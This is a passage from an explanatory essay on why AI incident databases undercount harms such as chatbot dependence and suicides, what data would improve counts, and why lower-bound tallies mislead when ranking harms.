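Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are poorly recorded in every language. Children's own accounts are missing too. Journalists, lawyers, regulators and other adults reported all the incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*.

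Such biases distort trends less than totals. If a database always records 2% of the cases of a certain harm, a doubling in its records means the harm has doubled. But that percentage almost certainly changed for suicides linked to chatbots. After the Raines sued in August 2025, reporters and lawyers were looking for similar cases, and bereaved families had a reason to check their children's chat histories.

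### Data that would help

Companies could regularly publish exposure figures like those OpenAI released once for suicidal planning. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends using companies' own audit data, including near misses that a safeguard caught. Outsiders would need to check the definitions, since a company can lower its reported failure rate by changing what it counts as a failure.

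Random samples of outputs don't depend on news coverage. Researchers could sample Grok's images in January 2026 because it posted them publicly. Private services would have to draw the samples themselves or give auditors access, which raises privacy problems. The samples would also have to be large. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so 100,000 random messages would include only about 50 such messages.

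Hotlines see material that never makes the news, but their totals need careful labels, as the flood of reports about Amazon's training data showed.

Duplicates are easier to fix. Software security has long used a shared catalogue, CVE, to give each publicly known flaw one permanent number. Kumar and colleagues follow that model for incidents involving AI agents. If the OECD, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database all used the same number for the same event, researchers could quickly merge their records. The people who maintain these records would first have to agree on what counts as one event, which is harder for a wave of racist videos than for a robocall.

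In the United States, a nonprofit called the Future Society wants a national database to which companies could report incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). This would help record a larger share of harms. Estimating how often harm occurs also requires knowing how much people use the systems, which the database would not show unless companies had to report it.

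### Is a poor count better than none?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many harms go unreported that even a database with some double counting is likely to give a reasonable lower bound for most of them. Government staff they interviewed said that even a minimum figure would be useful for risk assessments. This is fair when the question is whether a harm exists at all. Two well-documented suicides are enough to justify an investigation, even if no one knows how many people used the system.

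Lower bounds are a bad guide to priorities, though, because some harms are undercounted far more than others. Suppose a database has 200 records of one harm and 50 of another. If it includes half of all cases of the first and one in 60 of the second, the real numbers are 400 and 3,000, and an official who ranked the harms by records would put the smaller problem first. Such a ranking would probably neglect private and gradual harms, and people whose languages the databases barely cover.

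News coverage can also make a weak claim about frequency look like a research finding. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database wrote in a blog post that deepfake fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The "study" was an informal post, and the database behind it can't measure how common such fraud is, though the claim may well be true.
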